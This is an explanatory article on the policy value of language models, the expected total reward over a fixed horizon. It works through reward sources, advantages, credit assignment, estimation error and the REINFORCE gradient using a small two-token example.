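# Policy value of a language model: expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, and how well it measures quality

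## Text generation as a series of rewarded decisions

The policy value of a language model is the average total reward it receives per prompt, when the prompts come from a chosen source and the model may take only a fixed number of steps on each. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A reward is a number that a person, a program or a second model assigns to the result. Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 arithmetic problems and scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets 730 right, its estimated policy value on problems of that kind is 0.73. Developers try to raise this number with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by using scores on its own attempts. Theorists and benchmark makers use it to rank models.

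The terms "policy" and "value" come from the study of sequential decisions, which is decades older than language models. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do next, and its value is the sum of rewards one can expect from following it. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that "value" causes confusion because people also use it for moral principles. A model with a high policy value has good moral values only to the extent that the reward reflects them.

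### One token at a time

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Beam, which the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. A model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the model produces a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

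Because each token is drawn at random, one prompt can lead to many texts. Suppose a model is given the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Canberra" and 0.06 to "Sydney". About one run in seventeen will start with "Sydney", and the model will then compute every later probability from a text that contains the mistake. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Any single score for the model therefore has to combine many possible answers, some more likely than others.

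Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, call a language model in this role a probabilistic policy. The policy includes the sampling settings as well as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues sampled at a "temperature" of 0.7, a setting that makes likely tokens even more likely. The same weights at another temperature give different probabilities, so the policy is different and its policy value quite possibly is too.

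### States, actions and rewards

The Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of repeated choice under uncertainty. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a rule for how each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. Howard (2002) recalls an early commercial example, his work in the 1950s on catalogue mailings for the retailer Sears, Roebuck. The model had about 50 states, with transitions once a season, and the reward was the profit from a transition less the cost of the catalogues. The best policy differed from the one that earned the most in the current season because a mailing also affected later states, so a catalogue could be worth sending even if it lost money at first. Howard calculated that the best policy would raise profitability by a few per cent, or several million dollars a year.

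Text generation fits the same scheme. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the correspondence for a model that writes a single answer. A similar correspondence holds for an agent, which is a language model that works over many turns with tools such as a terminal or a web browser.

| Part | Mailing catalogues | Writing one answer | Working as an agent |
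|---|---|---|---|
| State | the customer's current category | the prompt and the tokens so far | the task and everything done and received so far |
| Action | which catalogues to send | the next token | the next command or message |
| Transition | the customer's category next season | the token joins the end of the text | the action and the reply to it join the record |
| Reward | profit less the cost of the catalogues | usually one score at the end | usually a check of the finished task |
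| End | none fixed | an end marker or a token limit | the agent stops or reaches a turn limit |

A trajectory is a full run from the prompt to the last token or turn. The return is the sum of its rewards, and the horizon, H, is the maximum number of steps counted. Many textbooks shrink later rewards by a discount factor so that an endless sum stays finite. Work on language models mostly omits the discount. Yang and colleagues say this is because responses have finite length. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the reason that developers want to improve the response as a whole, and a token does not matter less for coming late. Many programs also treat the entire response as one action with one reward, which does not change the policy value when the only reward comes at the end.

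"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This was an assumption about Sears customers, and perhaps a rough one, but it holds automatically for text because the state contains the whole history. Including the whole history also makes the number of states enormous. With Beam's vocabulary there are about 3.5 quadrillion ways to write the first three tokens of an answer, so nobody can tabulate a language model's states as Howard tabulated his 50.

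In most decision problems, the environment adds its own uncertainty, as when a customer ignores a catalogue. When a model writes an answer, the transition only appends the token it has just produced, and as Yang and colleagues note, all the chance lies in the policy. For agents, the environment adds uncertainty too, because a web search can return different pages on different days and a user can reply in many ways. An agent's policy value must therefore average over the environment's responses as well as the model's outputs, and the same agent can have different policy values in two test environments.

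### Where the reward comes from

Someone has to supply a procedure that turns text into a numerical reward, because the text itself doesn't contain one. For language models, this procedure is usually a verifier or a reward model.

A verifier marks an output correct (1) or incorrect (0). For mathematics, it can be a short program that compares the final answer with a known solution. For code, it can be a set of tests that the new program must pass. For agents, the verifier often checks the state of the environment after the agent has finished. For example, it runs tests on software the agent has repaired, regardless of how the agent made the repair. This kind of reward makes the policy value easy to interpret, because an average of 0.73 means that 73 per cent of attempts passed.

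Many tasks, such as summarization, have no such check, so developers collect human comparisons and train a reward model to predict them. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations of the same text and asked them to pick the best. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to score the chosen continuation above the other three. A fixed formula converts the scores into predicted choices. When two outputs are compared, a one-point lead means the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring output about 73 per cent of the time, and equal scores mean even odds.

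This procedure determines the difference in score between two outputs for the same prompt, but not where zero is. Adding ten points to every score would predict the same choices. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by convention, so that outputs of the original model averaged zero. An average reward of 0.73 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other averages from the same reward model. The human choices behind the scores are also noisy. When members of Ziegler's team judged four-way comparisons themselves, on sentiment and on summaries, they agreed with each other only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

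Yang and colleagues describe a third arrangement, in which developers prompt an existing language model to grade the output directly. Depending on the instructions, the grader either acts as a verifier, marking the output right or wrong, or scores it on a scale. Some reward models grade every step of a solution, such as the one Lightman and colleagues built for mathematics from human labels on individual reasoning steps. But most rewards for language models arrive only at the end, and every earlier step receives zero, so the "total" in "expected total reward" is a sum with a single non-zero term.

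The choice between these sources often depends on the prompts. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning data had an unambiguous check that a program could carry out, so the developers did not need a trained reward model, whose errors might have obscured the useful signal.

### Where reinforcement learning falls in training

Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Developers then usually train it to imitate examples of good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning, before they begin reinforcement learning. According to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, then added a "midtraining" stage with data on subjects such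 as programming and terminal use. Its reinforcement learning run produced more than 100 million trajectories in four weeks, and the company reports that results were still improving as it used more computing power.

Some developers add a preference-tuning stage, which pushes the model towards responses people like. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this part of training, developers often skip it when the goal is reasoning or agent work with checkable results.

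Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) gave a practical reason for this order in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>40</sup> possible ten-word sentences. A network that started by picking words at random would practically never write one that earned a reward, and without rewards it would have nothing to learn from. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started with a network already trained to imitate human text and gradually let it depart from imitation.

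Their paper also explains why imitation alone leaves a gap between training and use. During pretraining and fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from text that somebody else wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, so errors can accumulate. Policy value measures how the model performs in use, because it averages reward over trajectories the model itself produced. It can also be computed for a model that has had no reinforcement learning, such as a freshly pretrained one. A benchmark that reports average accuracy over sampled answers does something very close to this.

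### From machine repair to language models

The mathematics began with problems of industrial planning. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, considered a machine that makes items one after another, sometimes produces a defective one and sometimes breaks down. At each stage the operator may keep it running, inspect it or replace parts. Bellman defined the expected cost of making N items under the best policy and computed it from the expected cost of making N − 1. This is expected total reward over a fixed horizon, with costs in place of rewards. Howard's work for Sears led to a more direct way of finding the best policy, published in 1960. Both methods required the transition probabilities in advance. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a method that did not. Williams studied neural networks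 that produce random outputs and receive a score, and measured performance by the expected score because the input, the output and the score can all be random. The paper's family of learning rules, REINFORCE, changes the network's weights in a direction that on average raises the expected score. One version covers runs of several steps with a single score at the end, so it can be applied to a written answer that is scored as a whole. In 2015 Ranzato and colleagues applied REINFORCE to text, with the next word as the action. Their rewards were BLEU and ROUGE, two formulas that count the short word sequences an output shares with a human reference. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues replaced such formulas with a reward model, using a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's InstructGPT brought reinforcement learning to language models at scale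 in 2022, and DeepSeek-R1 later made verifiers popular.

Lambert and colleagues see a risk in borrowing these methods for language models. The methods were developed for problems such as keeping a physical system's energy use low, where a best behaviour usually exists and an engineer can specify it. A model of human preferences provides no such reference point, yet much the same procedure maximises its score.

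### The formula in words

Computing the policy value J(π) exactly would require listing every trajectory the model could produce within H steps from every possible prompt. For each prompt, one would add up the rewards along each trajectory and average these totals, weighting each by the trajectory's probability. J(π) is the average of these per-prompt averages, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. There are far too many trajectories to list, so in practice, as Lambert describes, developers sample some prompts, let the model respond and average the rewards.

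To use the formula, people have to choose the reward, the horizon (the maximum number of tokens), the prompts and the method of averaging. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 for the token that reaches a correct solution and 1 for every later token up to the horizon. With a horizon of 1,000 tokens, a model that solves a problem after 200 tokens receives about 800, where an ordinary verifier would give it 1, and a slower model with the same accuracy scores lower. A solution that would have arrived at token 1,200 receives no reward. The choice of prompts matters because a model can do well on school arithmetic and badly on questions about tax law. A plain mean weights every sampled response equally, so a developer who wants hard problems to count double, or who cares only about the best of ten attempts,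 has to compute a different number.

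## The definition, worked through by hand

In symbols, the policy value is

J(π) = E<sub>x∼ρ, τ∼π</sub> [ r(s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>) + r(s<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>) + … + r(s<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>H</sub>) ]

Here π is the policy, x is a prompt, ρ is the distribution that prompts are drawn from, and τ is the trajectory. At step h the model is in state s<sub>h</sub>, takes action a<sub>h</sub> and receives the reward r(s<sub>h</sub>, a<sub>h</sub>). The first state, s<sub>1</sub>, is the prompt. E is the expectation, an average that weights each possible outcome by its probability. The prompt and the trajectory that the policy produces from it vary from run to run, so the subscript of E lists them.

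The sum has H terms even though answers differ in length. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) treats a finished answer as a state that never changes and gives zero reward at every remaining step. With a horizon of 1,000, the sum for a 40-token answer ends with 960 zeros, which don't change its return.

To take the average, one needs the probability of each trajectory. For a written answer it is

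P(τ) = ρ(x) × π(a<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>) × π(a<sub>2</sub> | s<sub>2</sub>) × … × π(a<sub>H</sub> | s<sub>H</sub>)

where π(a<sub>h</sub> | s<sub>h</sub>) is the probability that the policy picks a<sub>h</sub> in state s<sub>h</sub>. For agents the product has a further factor at each step, the probability of the next state given the current state and action. For a written answer that factor is always 1. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out that training changes only the π factors. The prompts and the environment's behaviour stay as they were.

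### Two tokens and four possible answers

Suppose there is one prompt, the vocabulary has only two tokens, *a* and *b*, and every answer is two tokens long, so H = 2. The policy's first token is *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. A verifier accepts the answers *ab* and *ba* and rejects *aa* and *bb*. The policy finishes correctly with probability 0.5 after *a* and 0.9 after *b*.

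| Answer | Probability | Return | Probability × return |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| *ab* | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| *ba* | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| *bb* | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.66, which is the policy value. No individual answer scores 0.66, since each one gets either 0 or 1.

### The value of a partial answer

One can reach the same number by working backwards from the end, and this route also gives a value to each partial answer. The state value V(s) is the expected reward still to come from state s if the policy continues from there:

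V(s) = E [ r(s<sub>h</sub>, a<sub>h</sub>) + … + r(s<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>H</sub>) | s<sub>h</sub> = s ]

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) labels V with the step number, because in most decision problems the same state is worth less when fewer steps remain. The step number is unnecessary for text, because you can get it by counting the tokens in the state.

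The action value Q(s<sub>h</sub>, a<sub>h</sub>) is the expected reward from taking the particular action a<sub>h</sub> now and following the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between the two:

A(s<sub>h</sub>, a<sub>h</sub>) = Q(s<sub>h</sub>, a<sub>h</sub>) − V(s<sub>h</sub>)

It is positive if the action leads to more reward than the policy collects on average from that state.

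The backward calculation starts from the fact that V is zero after step H, because no later reward counts. Each earlier step then follows from the one after it:

Q(s<sub>h</sub>, a<sub>h</sub>) = r(s<sub>h</sub>, a<sub>h</sub>) + E [ V(s<sub>h+1</sub>) ]

V(s<sub>h</sub>) = the average of Q(s<sub>h</sub>, a<sub>h</sub>) over actions, weighted by π(a<sub>h</sub> | s<sub>h</sub>)

Bellman solved the machine-repair problem in the same way. The expectation E in the formula for Q matters only for agents, because their environment can respond to an action in several ways.

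In the two-token example, the second token brings a reward of 1 or 0 and nothing follows it, so the state value is 0.5 after *a* and 0.9 after *b*. The first token brings no reward, so its Q is the value of the state it leads to. The value of the prompt is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, as before. With many prompts, J(π) is the average of V over the prompts in ρ.

| Text so far | Next token | Q | V | Advantage |
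|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt only | *a* | 0.5 | 0.66 | −0.16 |
| prompt only | *b* | 0.9 | 0.66 | +0.24 |
| *a* | *a* | 0 | 0.5 | −0.50 |
| *a* | *b* | 1 | 0.5 | +0.50 |
| *b* | *a* | 1 | 0.9 | +0.10 |
| *b* | *b* | 0 | 0.9 | −0.90 |

In any state, the advantages average to zero when weighted by the policy's own probabilities (0.6 × −0.16 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0). An advantage also depends on how well the policy completes the rest of the answer. If the model learned to finish correctly 95 per cent of the time after *a*, the value of the prompt would rise to 0.93. The advantage of *a* would then rise to +0.02 and the advantage of *b* would fall to −0.03, even though the expected reward after *b* had not changed.

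Advantages also give the exact difference in value between two policies. Suppose a second policy starts with *a* or *b* with equal probability and finishes as before. Its value is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, a gain of 0.04. Weighting the old advantages by the new probabilities gives the same gain, 0.5 × −0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.04. This is an example of the performance difference lemma, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents as a basic tool of the field. Under the lemma, the gap in value equals the expected sum of the old policy's advantages along trajectories that the new policy produces. So a new policy that only picks actions with an old advantage of zero or more can't have a lower value than the old one.

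Researchers have measured state values in real models by having the model finish the same partial answer many times. In *Cliff Tokens* (2026), a model wrote one solution to each mathematics problem, then continued from successive points in that solution, 64 times from each. The researchers took the fraction of correct continuations as the success probability and looked for single tokens after which it dropped sharply. In solutions that had gone wrong, removing such a token and letting the model continue gave better results than leaving it in. With 64 continuations, an estimate near one half has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the method can find large drops but would often miss a drop of 0.16, as in the example.

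*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) studies the same quantity for chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It proves that, among runs that end in a correct answer, the chance of success rises on average with every token, and it interprets the rise as the accumulation of evidence. The two-token policy shows the same rise. Among its correct answers, 45 per cent start with *a* and 55 per cent with *b*, so the average state value after one token is about 0.72, up from 0.66. Over all answers, the average after one token is still 0.66. The rise is guaranteed because only successful runs are counted, so it would appear even for a policy that reasons badly.

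### Tokens, responses or turns as actions

In the calculation so far, each token is an action. We can instead treat the whole response as a single action. The prompt is then the only state, there are four possible actions (*aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*), and the reward comes immediately after the action. The probabilities and returns are the ones already listed, so the policy value is still 0.66. A problem with one decision per prompt is called a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The prompt is the context, and each possible response is a lever.

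In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) treat each turn of an agent as one step, so a complete reply is one action and H is the number of turns.

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes converting turns into tokens by placing the reward for a turn on the last token of the model's reply and giving the earlier tokens zero. Suppose a shopping agent writes 30 tokens to search for a product, 20 to open its page and 10 to buy it, and receives 1 for buying the right item. Its rewards are 0, 0 and 1 if we count by turns, or 59 zeros and then a 1 if we count by tokens, so the return is 1 either way. The trajectory's probability is also the same, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since every trajectory keeps its probability and its return, the policy value doesn't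 change.

This equality holds only if both ways of counting allow the same trajectories and discount rewards alike. A limit of three turns may cut off different runs than a limit of 60 tokens would. In training, Chen and colleagues discount later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per turn but do not discount per token, so the reward for the purchase would count as about 0.90 by turns and 1 by tokens.

Some changes to the rewards alter the total without changing the ranking of policies. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if every state is given any score Φ(s) and Φ(s<sub>h+1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>h</sub>) is added to the reward at each step. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this result. If the scores in the two-token example are the state values 0.66, 0.5 and 0.9, with zero at the end, the reward for starting with *a* becomes 0.5 − 0.66 = −0.16,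 and the reward for completing *ab* becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0.50. These are exactly the advantages in the table. Every answer's return falls by 0.66, so the first policy's value falls from 0.66 to 0 and the second's from 0.70 to 0.04. The gap between them is still 0.04, but a reader who saw only the 0 might conclude that the first policy never succeeds.

### Where credit can go

Whether the action is the whole response or a single token does matter for credit assignment, which Yang and colleagues define as working out which actions are responsible for a reward. Suppose the model has written *ab* and received a reward of 1. If the whole response is the action, there is one advantage, 1 − 0.66 = +0.34. Lambert describes the usual practice of copying this number to every token, so *a* and *b* would both get +0.34. If each token is an action, *a* gets −0.16 and *b* gets +0.50. These also sum to +0.34,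 but they distinguish the poor opening from the good recovery. For the wrong answer *bb*, copying gives both tokens −0.66, while the token-level advantages are +0.24 for the first *b* and −0.90 for the second, which is the mistake.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method popular for reasoning models, copies one number to every token in this way, as Shen and colleagues explain. Over many samples, the model still learns the right lesson about *a*. Half the answers that start with *a* are correct and give it +0.34, and the other half give it −0.66, so its average score is −0.16, the same as its token-level advantage. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, prove more generally that whole-response scores push training in the right direction on average, as long as the reward for a response equals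 the sum of the rewards its tokens deserve. This holds even if nobody knows the token rewards. Individual scores are noisy, though, and in the example *a* gets a positive score half the time even though it is worse than average.

He and colleagues also say that putting all the reward on the final token makes little intuitive sense, because a reader can grasp the main idea of a response after reading 80 per cent of it. Zhong and colleagues calculate what a learner could gain from a separate reward for each token. Their learner must find the best response to a single prompt, with N tokens in the vocabulary and H tokens in each response. With only total scores, it must try all N<sup>H</sup> responses. If a powerful model scores every token by how likely it would be to write that token itself, the learner can try far fewer, because it can rule out all responses that share an opening once that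 opening scores badly. In their example with two tokens and three steps, the number falls from eight to four.

I think it is easy to read too much into this result. The saving comes from extra information, supplied by a model that already rates the best response highly. Treating each token as an action adds no such information by itself if every reward but the last is zero. The calculation also leaves out what a neural network can learn about one response from trying a similar one.

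*RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the usual way of training language models reduces the sequence of decisions to a contextual bandit. This seems right for the policy value, since the two-token policy is worth 0.66 under either description. But partial answers still differ in value. They are worth 0.5 and 0.9 in the example, and *Cliff Tokens* reports sharp drops in value within real solutions. A training method that estimates V can use these differences directly, while one that copies a single score to every token does not.

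For agents, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) splits the problem into two questions, which turn was critical and which tokens mattered within it. *Turn-PPO* (2025) identifies a practical drawback of treating everything as one long sequence of tokens. Within a reply, each state is the last one plus a single token, but between replies the environment adds a whole block of text, and these jumps make state values harder to learn. *SeeUPO* (2026) favours treating whole replies as actions, partly because this makes it simpler to assign credit across turns.

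Chen and colleagues combine turn-level and token-level credit. The turn's advantage sets the average credit for a reply, and the token advantages raise or lower the credit for individual tokens around that average. The researchers compared this combination with each type alone, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop (a simulated shopping site). The combination had the highest average success rate on both. The error bars come from sampling each trained model three times, not from repeating the training, so luck in a single training run could account for some of the difference. All three versions were trained to succeed at the same tasks, so the method of assigning credit affected how high a policy value training reached but not how that value was defined.

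### A single reward at the end

When the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end, the expected return on a prompt equals the probability of getting a 1. The formula then reduces to

J(π) = E<sub>x∼ρ</sub> [ p(x) ]

where p(x) is the success probability, the chance that one sampled answer to prompt x is correct. Suppose the two-token policy also faces a harder prompt, on which it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If the two prompts are equally common, its policy value is 0.38. If the easier one makes up three quarters of the prompts, it is 0.52. The same simplification applies partway through an answer, where V(s) is the chance that the policy will finish correctly from there.

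### Payment from the first correct solution onward

Setlur and colleagues compare training methods with a reward they call bi-level, which is 1 at every token from the first correct solution onward. If that solution arrives at token k, the return is H − k + 1.

Suppose the horizon is 10 tokens. A careful policy reaches a correct solution at token 9 in 80 per cent of runs and fails in the rest. A successful run receives a reward of 1 at each of tokens 9 and 10, so the policy's value is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. A quick policy reaches a correct solution at token 4 in half its runs and fails in the rest. A successful run receives a reward of 1 at each of the seven tokens from 4 to 10, so the policy's value is 0.5 × 7 = 3.5.

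| Policy | One reward at the end | Bi-level, H = 10 | Bi-level, H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: 80% correct, at token 9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| Quick: 50% correct, at token 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

The careful policy is better with one reward at the end, but the quick one has more than twice its value with the bi-level reward and ten tokens. The models and prompts are identical in the two comparisons, so the ranking changes only because of the per-step reward. The careful policy overtakes the quick one once the horizon H reaches 17, because the five tokens it loses by being slow become a smaller share of the total.

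The backward calculation works unchanged for this reward. When the quick policy succeeds at token 4, it receives 1 immediately and 1 for each of the six remaining tokens, so Q for that token is 1 + 6 = 7. The state value just before the token is half of that, 3.5. State values can therefore be greater than 1, so they are no longer probabilities of success. You also can't tell the policy's accuracy from a bi-level score of 3.5, because a policy that always gets the right answer, but is equally likely to reach it at token 7 or token 8, has the same score.

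Under the bi-level reward, a model that has reached a correct solution also keeps receiving 1 at each step, whatever it writes next. If it gives the right answer at token 4 and replaces it with a wrong one at token 8, its return is still 7, whereas a verifier that checks only the final answer would give it 0. The rewards must continue even after the model stops writing, so the convention of adding zeros to a finished answer cannot apply. With those zeros, a model that solved the problem and stopped would score less than one that solved it and kept writing filler until the limit.

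## Estimating the value and raising it by training

With Beam's vocabulary and a horizon of 1,000 tokens, a single prompt has more than 10<sup>5000</sup> possible answers, so nobody can compute the exact value by listing them as in the two-token example. Developers instead draw n prompts, sample an answer to each and average the returns:

Ĵ = (R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub> + … + R<sub>n</sub>) / n

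Averaging the total reward over n sampled answers gives a Monte Carlo estimate of J(π). The model produces each answer in proportion to its probability, so a plain average gives each answer about the weight it has in the exact sum. Even if n is small, the estimates average out to J(π) over many repetitions, but any single estimate can differ noticeably from it.

Sampling is unnecessary for multiple-choice questions that a model answers with one letter. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reading the probability of the correct letter directly from the model, which gives p(x). This doesn't work when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of the correct letter then depends on the sampled reasoning.

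### How far off an estimate can be

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the whole experiment with new prompts and new answers. When every score is 0 or 1 and the prompts are independent, it is

SE = √( Ĵ × (1 − Ĵ) / n )

With 500 prompts, one answer each and a mean of 0.66, the standard error is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 500), or about 0.021. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about 0.62 to 0.70.

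Suppose a second model scores 0.69 on another 500 prompts from the same source. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 0.030, so the three-point gap between the models is no larger than its standard error. Two models with identical policy values would score three or more points apart in about three out of ten such comparisons. Each model would need roughly 1,900 prompts for a three-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

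A remedy that takes fewer resources is to give both models the same prompts and subtract their scores prompt by prompt. The same prompts tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation cancels. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by 11 points to pass the test when the analyst ignores the pairing, and by 8 points when the analyst uses it. Also averaging many answers per problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

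The formula also fails when prompts come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. For an Anthropic model on this test, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping, compared with 0.44 when he treated every question as independent.

### Several answers to each prompt

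An estimate varies for two reasons. A different draw of prompts might have been easier or harder, and the same model might have answered the same prompts differently. With K answers to each of n prompts, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is

( variance of p(x) across prompts + average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) / K ) / n

Extra answers per prompt shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6 when K = 1. Two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

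With 500 such prompts and four answers each, the correct standard error is about 0.016. Treating the 2,000 results as independent would give 0.011, which overstates the precision of the estimate. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, avoids this mistake by resampling prompts together with all their answers. If prompts are plentiful and the main limit is how many answers can be generated, using 2,000 prompts with one answer each would reduce the standard error to 0.011, so repeated answers are most useful when prompts are scarce.

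The relevant error depends on the prompt distribution ρ. If ρ is a broad source and the 500 prompts are a sample from it, the error includes both the variation between prompts and the variation in the model's answers. If ρ consists of exactly those 500 prompts, the error includes only the variation in the answers. Wang points out that a training curve measured repeatedly on one fixed test set shows only the variation in answers, so a smooth curve is weak evidence of how the model would do on other prompts.

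Wang also shows that careful analysis can extract more information from the same data. Two training runs started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and were tested on the same 500 software-repair tasks, SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis did not detect a clear difference between them. Comparing the runs task by task gave a gap of 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging each task's score over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. This averaging combines five slightly different policies, which is reasonable for comparing two training recipes but doesn't give the value of any one checkpoint.

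### The same weights at another temperature

Lowering the sampling temperature can reduce the noise by making the model give nearly the same answer every time, but it also changes the policy, so the estimate converges on a different number. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which the model's probability of the right answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. At temperature 1 the expected score is 2/3. At temperature 0 the model always picks the more likely answer, which raises the score to 3/4, the share of questions on which that answer is right.

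For the two-token policy, the change goes the other way. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of starting with *a* rises from 0.60 to 0.69 and the chance of finishing correctly after *b* rises from 0.90 to 0.99, but the value falls to 0.65. Close to temperature 0, the policy almost always starts with *a*, the worse opening, and its value falls to 0.5. Other settings, such as length limits and rules that discard unlikely tokens, matter for the same reason, so a reported policy value is incomplete without the settings used.

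### From sampled answers to a gradient

Training needs to know which change in the weights would raise the value. Write θ for the weights and ∇ for the gradient, the list of slopes that gives the effect of a small change in each weight. The policy value is a sum over trajectories, J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ), where R(τ) is the return. A trajectory's return does not depend on the weights, but its probability does, so

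∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇P(τ)

This sum again covers every possible trajectory. It is also not an average weighted by P(τ), so nobody can estimate it by sampling as it stands. The log-derivative identity solves this. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇P(τ) = P(τ) ∇log P(τ), and

∇J = E [ R(τ) ∇log P(τ) ]

The logarithm turns the product of probabilities in P(τ) into a sum. Only the policy's terms depend on the weights, so the others drop out, which leaves the REINFORCE formula:

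∇J = E [ R(τ) × ( ∇log π(a<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>) + … + ∇log π(a<sub>H</sub> | s<sub>H</sub>) ) ]

A program can sample an answer, compute the gradient of each token's log-probability, and multiply it by the return. The average of the results over many answers points in the direction that raises J fastest.

Two refinements reduce the noise, and both follow from one fact. In any state, the average of ∇log π(a | s) over the policy's own choices is zero. Each term π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) equals ∇π(a | s), and the probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0. Shen and colleagues use this to show that rewards received before an action contribute nothing on average to that action's term. One can drop them and keep only the rewards-to-go, G<sub>h</sub>, the sum of rewards from step h onward. For the same reason one can subtract a baseline b(s<sub>h</sub>), any number that doesn't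 depend on the action about to be taken:

∇J = E [ Σ<sub>h</sub> ( G<sub>h</sub> − b(s<sub>h</sub>) ) ∇log π(a<sub>h</sub> | s<sub>h</sub>) ]

If the baseline is the state value V(s<sub>h</sub>), the expression in brackets is, on average, the advantage.

### The gradient for the two-token policy

A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and a formula converts the scores to probabilities. With two tokens, π(*a*) = e<sup>z<sub>a</sub></sup> / (e<sup>z<sub>a</sub></sup> + e<sup>z<sub>b</sub></sup>). If z<sub>a</sub> rises slightly, log π(*a*) rises at the rate 1 − π(*a*) = 0.4 and log π(*b*) falls at the rate π(*a*) = 0.6. Each sampled answer then gives an estimate of the slope of J with respect to z<sub>a</sub> at the first step.

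| Answer | Probability | Return | Slope of log-probability of first token | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, baseline 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0.30 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.264 |
| *ab* | 0.30 | 1 | +0.4 | +0.400 | +0.136 |
| *ba* | 0.36 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.600 | −0.204 |
| *bb* | 0.04 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.396 |

Both columns of estimates have a probability-weighted average of −0.096. The slope for z<sub>b</sub> is +0.096. The advantages give the same numbers directly, because the slope for a token's logit is the token's probability times its advantage: 0.6 × −0.16 = −0.096 for *a* and 0.4 × 0.24 = +0.096 for *b*. Training should therefore make *b* more likely as the first token.

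Single estimates are much noisier than this average. Their standard deviation is 0.41 without the baseline and 0.20 with it, so the baseline reduces noise as much as collecting four times as many samples would. Adding these slopes to the two logits lowers the probability of *a* from 0.60 to about 0.55 and raises the policy value from 0.66 to about 0.68.

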